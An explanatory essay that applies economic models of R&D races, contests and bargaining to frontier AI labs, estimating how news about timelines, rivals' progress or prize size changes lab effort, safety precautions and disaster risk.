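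Discouragement can make firms quit too early. Song and Zhao found that when the first stage is probably solvable and research costs are high, one firm working alone can be more likely to finish the whole project than two competitors, because competitors quit early when they fear they are behind. Moscarini and Squintani, in *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information*, similarly found that when firms have private information about how hard an invention is, pessimistic firms can leave too soon, so an impatient planner would want more research than the race produces. If each firm's doubts come from its own limited evidence, publishing good news could correct a shortfall in effort.

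In AI, the feasibility effect probably matters most for newcomers and for particular methods. A lab that has spent billions of dollars on building AGI evidently thinks the goal is possible, so it mainly learns from a rival's success that it is losing.

### When nearness does not speed a lab up

A lab that is behind may give up when the finish looks close. Suppose it can't compete until it completes a data centre in three years. If the leader finishes at a rate of 0.1 a year, there is a 74% chance that the prize will still be available then. If news raises that rate to 0.4, the chance falls to 30%. The news may also mean that the laggard's own work will be easier once it starts, but not by enough to make up for the lower chance. In the basic model, each of two equal rivals expects 27% of the prize at V/k = 0.2 and never more than a third, so the value of entering still falls by about half.

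In the basic race model, no lab can fall behind, because a lab's chance of finishing depends only on its current spending. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* lets experience accumulate and finds that even a tiny head start can make the follower drop out if both would lose money by racing to the end. But Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, found conditions under which the follower works harder to catch up, so a forecaster cannot assume that laggards will quit.

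A lab already working at full capacity can't speed up in response to a larger prize. If chips or staff limited each lab in the example to 0.146 a year, doubling V would leave their pace unchanged while raising the joint choice to 0.119, so the excess would shrink from 0.068 to 0.027. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a similar limit. Each lab divides its computing between research, safety and customers, with 5% reserved for safety. Four competing labs each put the remaining 95% into research, so adding a fifth doesn't change the pace. Such limits may last only until the labs can buy more chips, and a forecast of a larger prize gives them a reason to order more.

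A forecast may also include a danger to the labs themselves. Suppose V/k = 0.4 and whoever finishes has a 25% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize and both labs' existing businesses. If the businesses are worth almost nothing, the danger cuts the expected prize by a quarter, and each lab's effort falls from 0.281 to 0.214. If each business is worth 1.5 times the prize, the labs' combined expected losses equal the expected gain from the prize, and they would stop if they decided together. When they compete, each still chooses an effort of 0.193. Each expects the other to finish eventually and put both businesses at risk anyway, so holding back mostly delays the danger and gives the rival a better chance at the prize.

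Once each business is worth more than three times the prize, though, a lab would rather stop if its rival stops. At four times, two outcomes are stable: both labs stop, or both race at about 0.143. Above roughly five times, the only stable outcome is for both to stop. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found the same progression, including a middle range where firms can either race or pace themselves, in a model where the danger depends on how far AI capabilities have outrun safety. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, describes firms in the high-danger case as facing a coordination problem, since each wants to stop only if the other does.

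### What the basic race leaves out

The joint choice in the example is the pace that is best for the two labs, which may be too slow for everyone else. With no accidents, the rivals' pace of 0.146 would be ideal for society if the invention were worth about 2.9 times as much to the world as to the winner. After the forecast doubles V/k, that multiple rises to about 4.6. Whether the extra speed is wasteful therefore depends on how much of the benefit of advanced AI would go to people outside the winning lab.

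The model also includes only one research project. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, found that competing firms put too many resources into the most rewarding research problems and tackle them too soon. A forecast that makes one route to AGI look more promising than others could draw researchers away from other useful work, even if total effort stays the same.

Accidents are the most serious omission. In the basic race, speed only costs money. The last example added a 25% risk of disaster at the finish, but that risk was the same at any speed, and the labs could not reduce it by taking precautions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* makes the danger depend on pace. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower labs reach each level of capability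 with more safety knowledge, but spend longer exposed to that level's dangers.

In the paper's main scenario, three rival labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If the labs still chose separately but arriving early no longer helped them win, they would take 55 months and the chance would be 12%. The racing speed and the 75% are assumptions, and the paper sets the strength of the contest to fit them, so the figures illustrate how rivalry could add to danger but are not a forecast of how much it will.

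The same model contains a reason to hurry that is unrelated to beating a rival. If the period takes 9 months at full speed instead of 18, and the total danger is still 75%, each month is more dangerous. At the racing pace, one month less of exposure then removes 6.4 percentage points of cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the period) instead of 2.6, while the loss of safety knowledge from hurrying adds about 11 points in both cases. Hurrying still adds danger on balance, but less than in the 18-month case. This assumes that the danger ends once AI has surpassed human scientists. If it continues after that, hurrying also brings the later dangers sooner, when there is less safety knowledge.

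## Estimate how effort changes when rivals can see each other's progress

In a race with several stages, a lab can learn from news how far it is from its rival as well as from the prize. In most models of such races, rivals work hardest when they are level and close to the finish, and ease off once one of them is clearly ahead. A lab that has fallen behind gains less from its next success, so it slows down or quits, which economists call the discouragement effect.

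### A race with two steps to go

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, worked out a race in which two firms must complete the same number of stages and each always knows how many the other has left. Let the prize be worth 1. As in Lee and Wilde's model, a firm's effort x is its chance per year of completing its current stage. Effort costs x²/2 a year, and the firms do not discount the future. If the rival's effort is y, a firm's position is worth

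Q = (xS + yF − x²/2) / (x + y)

where S is the value of the firm's position if it completes the next stage first, and F is the value if its rival does. The firm does best by choosing x = S − Q, so its effort equals what it would gain by completing the stage.

S and F are the values of later positions, so the calculation has to start at the end of the race and work backwards.

When both firms have one step left, the next success wins, so S is 1 and F is 0. The firms are identical and choose the same effort, which simplifies the formula to Q = 1/2 − x/4. Combining this with x = 1 − Q gives an effort of 2/3 and a value of 1/3 for each firm.

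Now suppose one firm has one step left and the other has two. If the leader succeeds, it wins 1. If the follower succeeds, the firms are level, which is worth only 1/3 to each. Solving the two firms' equations gives efforts of about 0.38 for the leader and 0.25 for the follower. The leader's position is worth 0.62 and the follower's is worth 0.08.

At the start, both firms have two steps left. The first to complete a step becomes the leader, with an expected payoff of 0.62, and the other becomes the follower, with 0.08. Each firm chooses an effort of 0.36 at the start and has an expected payoff of 0.26.

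| Steps left | Effort | Combined effort | Value of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two each | 0.36 each | 0.72 | 0.26 each |
| Leader one, follower two | 0.38 and 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.62 and 0.08 |
| One each | 0.67 each | 1.33 | 0.33 each |

When the first firm pulls ahead, it speeds up slightly and its rival slows by almost a third. The leader then wins about 80% of the time. But if the follower catches up, combined effort more than doubles and combined spending more than quadruples. The former leader now has more to lose, and its rival is one success away from the whole prize.

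A wider gap has a stronger effect. Vickers found that a leader with one step left chooses an effort of only 0.17 if its rival has three left, and the rival chooses 0.07. If the leader has two steps left and the rival still has three, the leader chooses 0.31, so in this case having a close rival raises the leader's effort more than being close to the finish does.

Vickers also solved a version that resembles a tug-of-war, in which the prize goes to whoever first gets a set number of stages ahead. If that number is large, level rivals each choose an effort of about 0.30. With a one-stage gap, the leader stays at 0.30 and the follower drops to 0.15. With a two-stage gap, the leader drops to 0.15 and the follower to 0.04. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) also found, in its main model, that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap closes.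 Another paper titled *Racing with uncertainty* tested their multistage patent race in the laboratory and found only limited support for the theory.

These leaders relax so much partly because, without discounting, a firm with no rival would save money by working as slowly as possible. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, added discounting and a fixed cost of staying in a two-stage race. They proved that the leader still works harder than the follower and that both speed up if the follower catches up. But when one firm first takes the lead, it may either speed up because it is closer to the finish or slow down because it faces weaker competition. In most of their simulations, the leader sped up and the follower slowed or quit.

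Information that helps a laggard catch up therefore has a different effect from information that only shows that it is behind. Grossman and Shapiro considered a case in which the leader licenses its first-stage result to its rival. The licence saves the rival from repeating the work, but it also moves both firms into the most intense part of the race. In Vickers's example, giving the follower the missing step would cut the average time to the finish from 1.9 years to 0.75 and lower the firms' combined value from 0.70 to 0.67. Publishing a technique that rivals lack could have the same effect, whereas a credible report that a lab is well ahead would tend to slow its rivals down.

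### When a small lead ends the race

In Vickers's race, the follower keeps trying because it might get lucky. Without luck, a small lead can decide the race. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the winner of such a race often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, gives a simplified version. Two players take turns moving towards a finish line, and the prize is worth between 6 and 7 to each. On each turn a player can stay put, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. A player within two steps of the finish on its own turn can always win. So if both start three steps away, the first to move takes a single step. Its rival cannot finish in one turn, and the leader will be able to finish on the next, so the rival gives up. The leader then takes the remaining two steps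 one at a time, for a total cost of 3.

The rival gives up because the leader would take two steps at once if challenged. The leader never has to carry out this threat, but it must be capable of the faster pace for the threat to work. Spare computing capacity might deter a lab's rivals in the same way.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) shows how a tiny head start can drive a follower out, and also explains when followers stay in. To stay in, a follower needs a chance to leapfrog, which means becoming the favourite, not just winning by luck from behind. It might get this chance by completing an uncertain early stage first, or by gaining ground before the leader notices.

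In a model of unnoticed gains, each firm adds zero, one or two units of knowledge per period and sees its rival's choice only when the period is over. Suppose the prize is 10, one unit costs 1 and two cost 3, and the leader needs one more unit while the follower needs two. If the leader always added one unit, the follower would add two and tie. If the leader always added two, the follower would quit, and the leader's second unit would be a waste of money. In equilibrium both firms therefore vary their choices unpredictably, with the leader adding one unit 60% of the time and the follower quitting 60% of the time. A follower two or more units behind always quits.

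Halving the delay in seeing a rival's move halves the largest gap at which a follower will still compete. With no delay, only level firms compete. Better monitoring can therefore end a race sooner by making small leads decisive. In the model, a forecast that the prize is worth more also makes level firms sprint for longer, but it changes nothing if one firm is already two units ahead.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

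Labs choose when to release their work as well as how hard to work. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms whose inventions improve at random times. Either firm can end the race by patenting, and the first to patent has an advantage. In the model, the race lasts longer on average when each firm's progress is secret, provided a firm's advantage from patenting first depends at least as much on its own progress as on its rival's.

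If two competing firms can both see that one is nearly ready to patent, the other wants to patent just before it. The first firm expects this and wants to move earlier still, so both settle for a much less developed invention. Secrecy weakens this pressure but doesn't remove it. Neither firm knows when its rival is nearly ready, but the longer the rival stays silent, the more progress it has probably made, so each firm becomes willing to patent less and less valuable work.

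Hopenhayn and Squintani found that even when firms keep their progress secret, rivals stop developing their inventions earlier than they would if they decided jointly, provided each firm's progress affects only its own payoff. In *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (2016), they fitted a related model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s. They estimated that the best research time for society was 43% longer than the time firms actually took, and that the innovations firms patented had 62% of the social value of the best ones. That estimate depends on growth rates they could not observe and had to infer from the model.

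Visible progress can also change what kind of work a laggard does. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025), firms can develop a product with existing technology or first look for a better method. Suppose that, on average, the existing technology takes five years, while finding the better method takes two and a half and finishing with it takes one more. Both firms then start by looking for the better method. If one firm visibly finds it, the other has a 17% chance of winning if it switches at once to the existing technology and a 14% chance if it keeps searching. It therefore switches, even though the better method is faster on average. If the discovery is secret, the laggard can't react to it, so it keeps searching or, after a while, moves only part of its resources to the existing technology.

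A firm that finds the better method may not want to reveal it. Patenting lets it charge its rival for a licence, but the rival also learns from the patent that it needs to change its approach, which strengthens the rival's bargaining position. Kim and Poggi found that firms conceal their discoveries when the prize is large and the law strongly protects a firm that was secretly using a method before someone else patented it. When that protection is weaker, firms patent and license their discoveries, which speeds up the whole race. Firms in Song and Zhao's study also concealed later successes, to encourage a rival to give up.

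A large prize could make labs race harder and also make forecasting more difficult. If labs respond to higher stakes by publishing less, outsiders will know less about the gap between them when that gap matters more.

### When a contest organiser should reveal the score

Rivals who can see each other's progress compete harder in close races and less hard in uneven ones, so neither visibility nor secrecy always raises effort. Economists who study contests have compared the average size of these effects, usually by asking whether an organiser who wants to maximise effort, such as an employer offering a promotion, should announce interim results.

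Masaki Aoyagi's *Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* (2010) found that the effect of revealing the score on effort depends on how the burden of extra effort grows as contestants work harder. In the contest it models, performance is effort plus luck. Halfway through, an extra unit of effort is worth a lot to both contestants if the score is close, and little to either if it is not. Contestants who don't know the score choose their effort based on its average value across the possible scores.

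Suppose an extra unit of effort is worth 9 in a close contest and 1 in an uneven one, and the two are equally likely. A contestant works until the cost of one more unit equals its value. If the total cost of effort e is e²/2, one more unit costs e. A contestant who sees the score therefore exerts 9 units of effort in a close contest and 1 in an uneven one, which averages 5. Without the score, an extra unit is worth 5 on average, so effort is also 5.

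| Cost of effort e | Cost of one more unit | Average effort, score announced | Effort, score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| e³/3 | e² | 2 | 2.24 |
| e²/2 | e | 5 | 5 |
| (2/3)e^1.5 | √e | 41 | 25 |

In the top row, each unit of effort is harder to add than the last, by a growing margin, so contestants add little effort when the score is close but cut back a lot when it is not. The organiser should hide the score. In the bottom row, that margin shrinks, so contestants add a great deal of effort when the score is close, and the organiser should announce it. A lab that is already using all its chips and staff resembles the top row, since it can't do much more even in a close race. A lab that can easily rent more computing is nearer the bottom row.

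Contestants may also be unsure of their own ability. Florian Ederer's *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments* (2010) shows that they then learn from interim results how much their effort is likely to achieve, as well as who is ahead. If ability makes effort more productive, good results encourage the more able contestants to work harder. Announcing results also gives everyone a reason to work hard early, because a strong early result may convince a rival that it is outclassed. Disclosure raises effort when these effects outweigh the discouragement of contestants who learn they are behind.

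In other contests, nobody knows whether the task is possible. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) found that the best disclosure policy for these contests depends on how the organiser divides the prize. The organiser should announce any success at once if the first to succeed takes the whole prize, but it can be better to keep successes secret if everyone who succeeds by the deadline shares it equally.

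A hypothetical contest shows why. In the last month, a contestant thinks there is a 50% chance that the task is feasible and, if it is, a 60% chance that a rival has already done it. A month's work on a feasible task succeeds 10% of the time, and the prize is 100.

- If the winner takes all and the organiser would have announced a success, silence means that the prize is still available. It also lowers the chance that the task is feasible to 29%, so the month's work is worth 2.9.
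- If the winner takes all and successes are secret, the work pays only if the task is feasible and the rival has not done it. The chance of that is 20%, so the work is worth 2.
- If those who succeed share the prize and successes are secret, the contestant can also earn 50 when the rival has already succeeded. The work is then worth 3.5, ignoring the small chance that both succeed in the same month.

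If a month's work costs 2.5, the contestant gives up only under the second arrangement. This sharing differs from a windfall pledge, which would pay even people who never succeed.

News of partial progress is harder for an organiser to handle because, as in Choi's race, it can either encourage or discourage those who are behind. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019) found in *Designing Dynamic Contests* that an organiser can do better by staying silent at first and disclosing progress later. Contestants start out optimistic and need no encouragement, but after repeated failures, evidence that somebody has got through the first stage can keep the others from quitting. Prizes for intermediate steps can also spread this information.

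### When more effort is the harm

A contest organiser wants more effort, but in a dangerous race extra effort may cause the harm. In that case, advice from contest research has to be reversed. If labs can readily speed up, a public ranking would raise effort, which would help an organiser but make a dangerous race worse. If labs are near their limits, a public ranking could lower average effort. If the first lab to succeed takes nearly everything, keeping success secret could make the others give up sooner, although they might also keep working after the race is over.

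Announcing the score can add danger even when it leaves average effort unchanged, as forecasts can in the basic race. In the middle row of the cost table, average effort is 5 whether or not contestants know the score. But if the chance of an accident grows with the square of effort, announcing the score raises the average danger by 64%. In the top row, announcing the score lowers average effort by about a tenth but leaves this danger unchanged.

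A contest organiser usually chooses a disclosure policy before anyone knows who is ahead, whereas someone who already has evidence about the gap between two labs can judge whether publishing it will calm or intensify the race. But if people publish only the calming evidence, others may read silence as bad news, as with timeline forecasts.

Seeing a rival's effort promptly can support restraint, even when seeing its progress would undermine that restraint. Weyant and Yao (2005), in *Strategic R&D Investment Under Uncertainty in Information Technology*, found that two firms can both hold back from investing if each would quickly notice the other starting, but try to pre-empt each other if detection is slow. Fudenberg and Koh similarly found that a race with a shared disaster can go further when competitors are slow to detect a rival's decision to stop.

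The table shows the expected effort of two labs that are competing for the same prize and have no agreement to slow down. A lab with no information about its rival is assumed to respond to the average of the positions it thinks possible.

| Gap between the labs | Progress visible | Progress hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Level, far from the finish | Moderate effort from both | Similar or somewhat lower, since neither knows they are level |
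| Level, near the finish | Highest effort from both, with pressure to release early | Lower effort and later release |
| Small lead | The leader works harder than the follower, which may quit if it cannot overtake | The follower keeps trying because it may not be behind |
| Large lead | The follower slows or quits, and an unhurried leader eases off | Both work harder than they would if they knew the gap |
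| The follower catches up | Both speed up sharply | The leader does not react until it finds out |
| One lab proves a doubtful goal feasible | A doubtful follower may speed up, while a confident one slows | Doubts persist, and the follower may quit sooner |

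## Estimate what the news does to safety precautions

In most of the races so far, labs sped up by spending more. A lab can also speed up by testing its systems less, which makes a faster race more dangerous even if no lab spends more. The assumption that precautions slow a developer down is called the safety-speed trade-off. Researchers who build it into their models disagree about whether labs take more care when they know how their rivals are doing.

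### A leader can be only as careful as its lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

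Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard. Losing is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s. The laggard therefore prefers to overtake whenever es is greater than Δ, and the most safety the leader can afford is

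s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With full enmity, a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.6 gives 40%. If enmity (e) is 0.5, the same leads give 80% and 0%. The leader wins in every case, but the laggard's threat to overtake determines how dangerous the leader's AI is.

### How much the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two in which the teams know less. They assumed each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Giving up all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, so when µ is high, capability matters more than skipping precautions.

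If no team knows any capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the danger in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), again capped at 1.

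If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1). For two teams with full enmity (n = 2, e = 1), that is x/2. A rival with capability y that follows the same rule scores y/2, so a team that scores x − s beats every rival whose y is below 2(x − s). The team's expected payoff is proportional to s(x − s), which is highest when s = x/2.

For two teams, the report's formulas give these chances of disaster:

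| Enmity | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than having information, a result Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". Their 2013 report could argue that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was. But a lab that tests its own models today knows a good deal about itself, so most publishers can't choose complete ignorance. The practical question is what happens when such a lab also learns about its rivals.

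With full enmity, knowing every team's capability is harmless on average when µ is 1 and harmful when µ is higher. Teams that know only their own capability take big risks only if they are weak, and a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too, which soon becomes very unlikely as µ rises. Teams that know every capability take big risks whenever the top two are close, which remains fairly common. With less enmity the result can reverse, as in the bottom row, because a team that wouldn't much mind losing stops competing once it knows it is well behind.

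The averages combine cases where publication makes the race safer with cases where it makes it more dangerous, and the difference matters to anyone who already knows the gap. With full enmity and µ = 1, the leader's safety is half its capability without publication and equals its lead with publication. Publication makes the race safer if the laggard has less than half the leader's capability, and more dangerous if it has more than half. Each happens half the time, and the effects cancel out. When µ is above 1, the harm outweighs the benefit on average, because a lead beyond 1 adds no further safety while a narrow lead is just as dangerous as before.

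In the same example, however, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 62.5% if one team secretly learns the other's capability and the other suspects nothing. If the informed team is ahead, it can take more precautions and still win. If it is slightly behind, it can cut precautions just enough to overtake, but the extra care in the first case outweighs the extra recklessness in the second.

### Adding luck to the race

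In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept the rest of the set-up for two rivals but let the one with the lower score win sometimes. If the rivals' scores are k₁ and k₂, the chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + exp[−m(k₁ − k₂)])

The parameter m, decisiveness, measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the winner is random. As m grows, the race approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are well understood. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort had no predictable effect. By 1942, the US government could forecast fairly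 accurately how long the work would take.

The effect of luck is easy to calculate for two labs that know they are level, assuming full enmity. If a lab cuts safety slightly, its chance of winning rises at a rate of m/4, and winning is worth s. The cut also adds danger in the half of cases where the lab would have won anyway. The gain and the added danger balance at s = 2/m, so level labs are completely safe when m is 2 or less.

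The table extends the calculation to labs that know one of them is ahead. These are illustrative solutions of the model with full enmity.

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Disaster risk, labs level | Disaster risk, capability lead of 0.1 | Disaster risk, capability lead of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 6 | 65% | 67% | 66% | 46% |
| 20 | 88% | 90% | 88% | 50% |
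| No luck | 100% | 100% | 90% | 40% |

News about the gap can therefore increase or reduce precautions. The harm from learning that rivals are close outweighs the benefit only in highly decisive races. In races decided almost entirely by luck, nobody cuts precautions and the information makes no difference.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, publicity becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness exceeds 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a lab that is even with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 65% by lowering its safety by 0.1. If it abandoned all precautions while its rival kept all of them, it would win 99.8% of the time. A publisher can ask people who know the technology whether skipping tests would help a lab that much. If it would help much less, openness is safer in this example.

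The figure of 6 is not a general threshold. With the same µ and enmity but no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49% chance of disaster whether capabilities are private or public. Emery-Xu and colleagues were therefore comparing private and public capabilities at a point where the older model shows almost no difference between them. A higher µ would make publicity more dangerous in that model, and luck could then reverse the answer at a different point.

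Luck reduces the danger of labs knowing each other's capabilities faster than it reduces the danger of secrecy, because it matters most between close rivals. When two labs know they are almost level, a tiny difference in performance can decide the race, and even moderate luck removes much of the reward for cutting precautions to gain that edge. Labs that don't know each other's capabilities mostly face rivals some distance away, so a little luck hardly changes their odds and they cut precautions much as before.

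### The objection about the sudden jump

The online essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* attributes the problem to the assumption that even a tiny lead always wins. Under that assumption, a competitor's chance of winning jumps from 0 to 1 when its score passes its rival's, so a trivial cut in safety can win the entire prize.

Suppose two labs are tied and fully careful, and losing is worth nothing to either. Each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If the higher score always wins, a lab that lowers its safety by 0.01 is certain to win, and its expected payoff rises to 0.99. Its rival has the same incentive, so they undercut each other until no precautions remain. With decisiveness of 6, the same cut raises a lab's chance of winning only to 51.5% and its expected payoff to 0.51. The lab still gains from the cut, but the incentive disappears at a safety level of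 one-third. With decisiveness of 2, the cut lowers the expected payoff to slightly below 0.5, so the lab keeps its precautions.

Ignorance of capabilities has the same effect as luck. If the higher score always wins, neither lab knows any capability, and µ is 2, lowering safety by 0.01 raises the chance of winning by half a percentage point, the same gain as for level labs when decisiveness is 2. Secrecy protects labs in *Racing to the Precipice* because nothing else in the model smooths the jump in the chance of winning. If real AI research already involves plenty of luck, or if coming second is still profitable, secrecy adds less protection.

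The two papers therefore disagree more about how AI races are won than about information. Even without luck in its model, *Racing to the Precipice* has cases where public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, and Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that rivals ignorant of their own capabilities are at least as safe as rivals who know them. In an online summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI labs regularly publish capability results and still invest heavily in safety, contrary to what the older model predicts for close rivals. This is weak evidence that the race was not highly decisive. Labs might also invest in safety because customers want it or because enmity between them is low, and nobody observed how much they would have invested had they known less about each other.

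Emery-Xu and colleagues also reject the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing lab may test dangerous systems too. When the loser's precautions also matter, each lab controls less of the total risk and has less reason to take care. The older model is safest when nobody knows any capability. In that condition, if the higher score always wins and µ and enmity are 1.44 and 0.9 as before, the chance of disaster is 20% if only the winner's precautions count and 56% if both labs' count equally.

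In both models, each rival chooses its precautions once, but real labs can react when a rival changes course. Fudenberg and Koh found that when rivals can react, hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including theirs, and to check its assumptions against real races.

### News that changes the stakes or the odds

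A report can affect precautions even if it doesn't reveal who is ahead. A timeline forecast, for example, may persuade labs that the route to AGI is now clear and that steady effort will be rewarded, which raises the decisiveness they perceive. With full enmity, two evenly matched labs that raised their estimate of decisiveness from 2 to 6 would go from complete safety to a 67% chance of disaster, even if the true figure hadn't changed. For this reason, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can add risk. A forecaster who is sure about the date but unsure which methods will work should make both points equally prominent.

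News about the size of the prize affects safety by changing enmity, because losing hurts more if the winner gains a lasting advantage. With two teams and µ = 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 0% to 50% when neither team knows any capability, and from 42% to 67% when both teams know both capabilities. News that a disaster would be worse for the competitors themselves works in the other direction. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that greater harm to the competitors from a disaster never reduces expected safety, whatever the rivals know about each other.

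A report might also reveal that more teams are seriously competing than anyone thought. With full enmity, µ = 2 and public capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model from 42% to 67%. When teams know only their own capabilities, extra rivals can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak, reckless teams. In that case, with enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5% when µ is 6, but raises it from 19% to 44% when µ is 2.

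Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, get a less ambiguous answer from a model in which each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources are fixed, adding firms shifts spending towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them, because a firm that dropped out would still be exposed to the catastrophe, as in the earlier example of a race that could destroy both labs' businesses. Publishing convincing evidence that AGI is a bad bet might therefore not persuade any firm in a crowded industry to stop.

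Evidence about budgets is harder to interpret. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that the effect on danger changes sign at the same critical number of firms. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's three authors work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has enough for both speed and precautions. News that a rival has bought more chips therefore does not always mean that the danger has increased, though it could still prompt others to hurry.

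The same model suggests that news clearly helps when it convinces a firm's rivals that the firm has committed to more safety and a slower pace. The rivals then slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off.

### Capable laggards and safety research

The claim that a wide gap makes a race safer needs an exception for laggards that can still win by taking risks. The results for a decisiveness of 2 hint at this, since the risk is zero when the labs are level but 8% when one is ahead by 0.6. With that gap, the leader takes full precautions, but the laggard takes fewer and still has a fair chance of winning by luck.

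*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines such laggards in a race where knowledge grows over time. In each period, two states choose whether to wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology they can build, or deploy a weaker version they understand better. In one example, the most powerful version carries an 11% risk of disaster and a version one level below carries 1%. A laggard that catches up can therefore get the same performance as before at much lower risk.

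If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard waits until it has caught up, so a wide gap is safer than a close race. If enmity is high and the laggard might win with its current technology, it deploys at once, so a close race is safer. The leader may then also take more risks, to finish before its rival causes a disaster. In the paper's model, both states always know how far each has got, so the results show the effect of the gap's size but not the effect of revealing it. Still, it is worth checking whether the laggard could win with its current technology before publishing evidence of a wide gap to calm a race.

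Sharing technical knowledge with the laggard raises the same issue. A hostile laggard that is already capable may become more careful when it catches up, but one that was too weak to compete may become just capable enough to gamble. Stafford and colleagues warn that greater openness could dramatically raise the risk for this reason.

They also found that safety research can increase danger by making competitors willing to deploy technology they had been holding back. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, the competitors' choices depend on the disaster risk per attempt of the most powerful version. Above about 20%, the leader and the laggard can both hold back while one is ahead, and use a safer version if they draw level. Between about 17% and 20%, only the laggard holds back. Below 17%, both deploy their most powerful versions immediately.

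Suppose a research group finds a way to cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16%. If the competitors had been holding back, as was possible at 21%, the paper's numbers imply that the chance of the race ending in disaster would rise from about 4% to about 17%. Deploying immediately would be as safe as before only if the research cut the risk per attempt to roughly 3.5%. Smaller improvements would help if the competitors were already deploying their most powerful versions, which is more likely when enmity is high. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that competitors choose it instead.

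## Check whether the news makes a bargain harder or easier

Rivals have a reason to negotiate limits if they expect a race to harm them both. News about AI can make a deal easier to reach by settling a disagreement about who is stronger, or impossible by revealing that one side will soon be strong enough to ignore the deal. Political scientists worked out both effects while studying why wars happen, and their models also fit milder conflicts, such as sabotage, that leave both sides worse off.

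### Why a deal should exist

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is costly and both sides would do better to agree on its likely outcome without fighting. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war for the whole sum, which costs each of them $20 and which each has an even chance of winning. War is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. The set of deals that both sides prefer to conflict is called the bargaining range, and here it gives each state between $30 and $70.

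More generally, if A would win a war with probability p, and the war would do damage c₁ to A and c₂ to the other side, as shares of what is at stake, both sides do better with a deal that gives A a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. A higher p shifts this range in A's favor without changing its width. News that a conflict over AI would hurt both sides more widens the range, which leaves them more deals to choose from.

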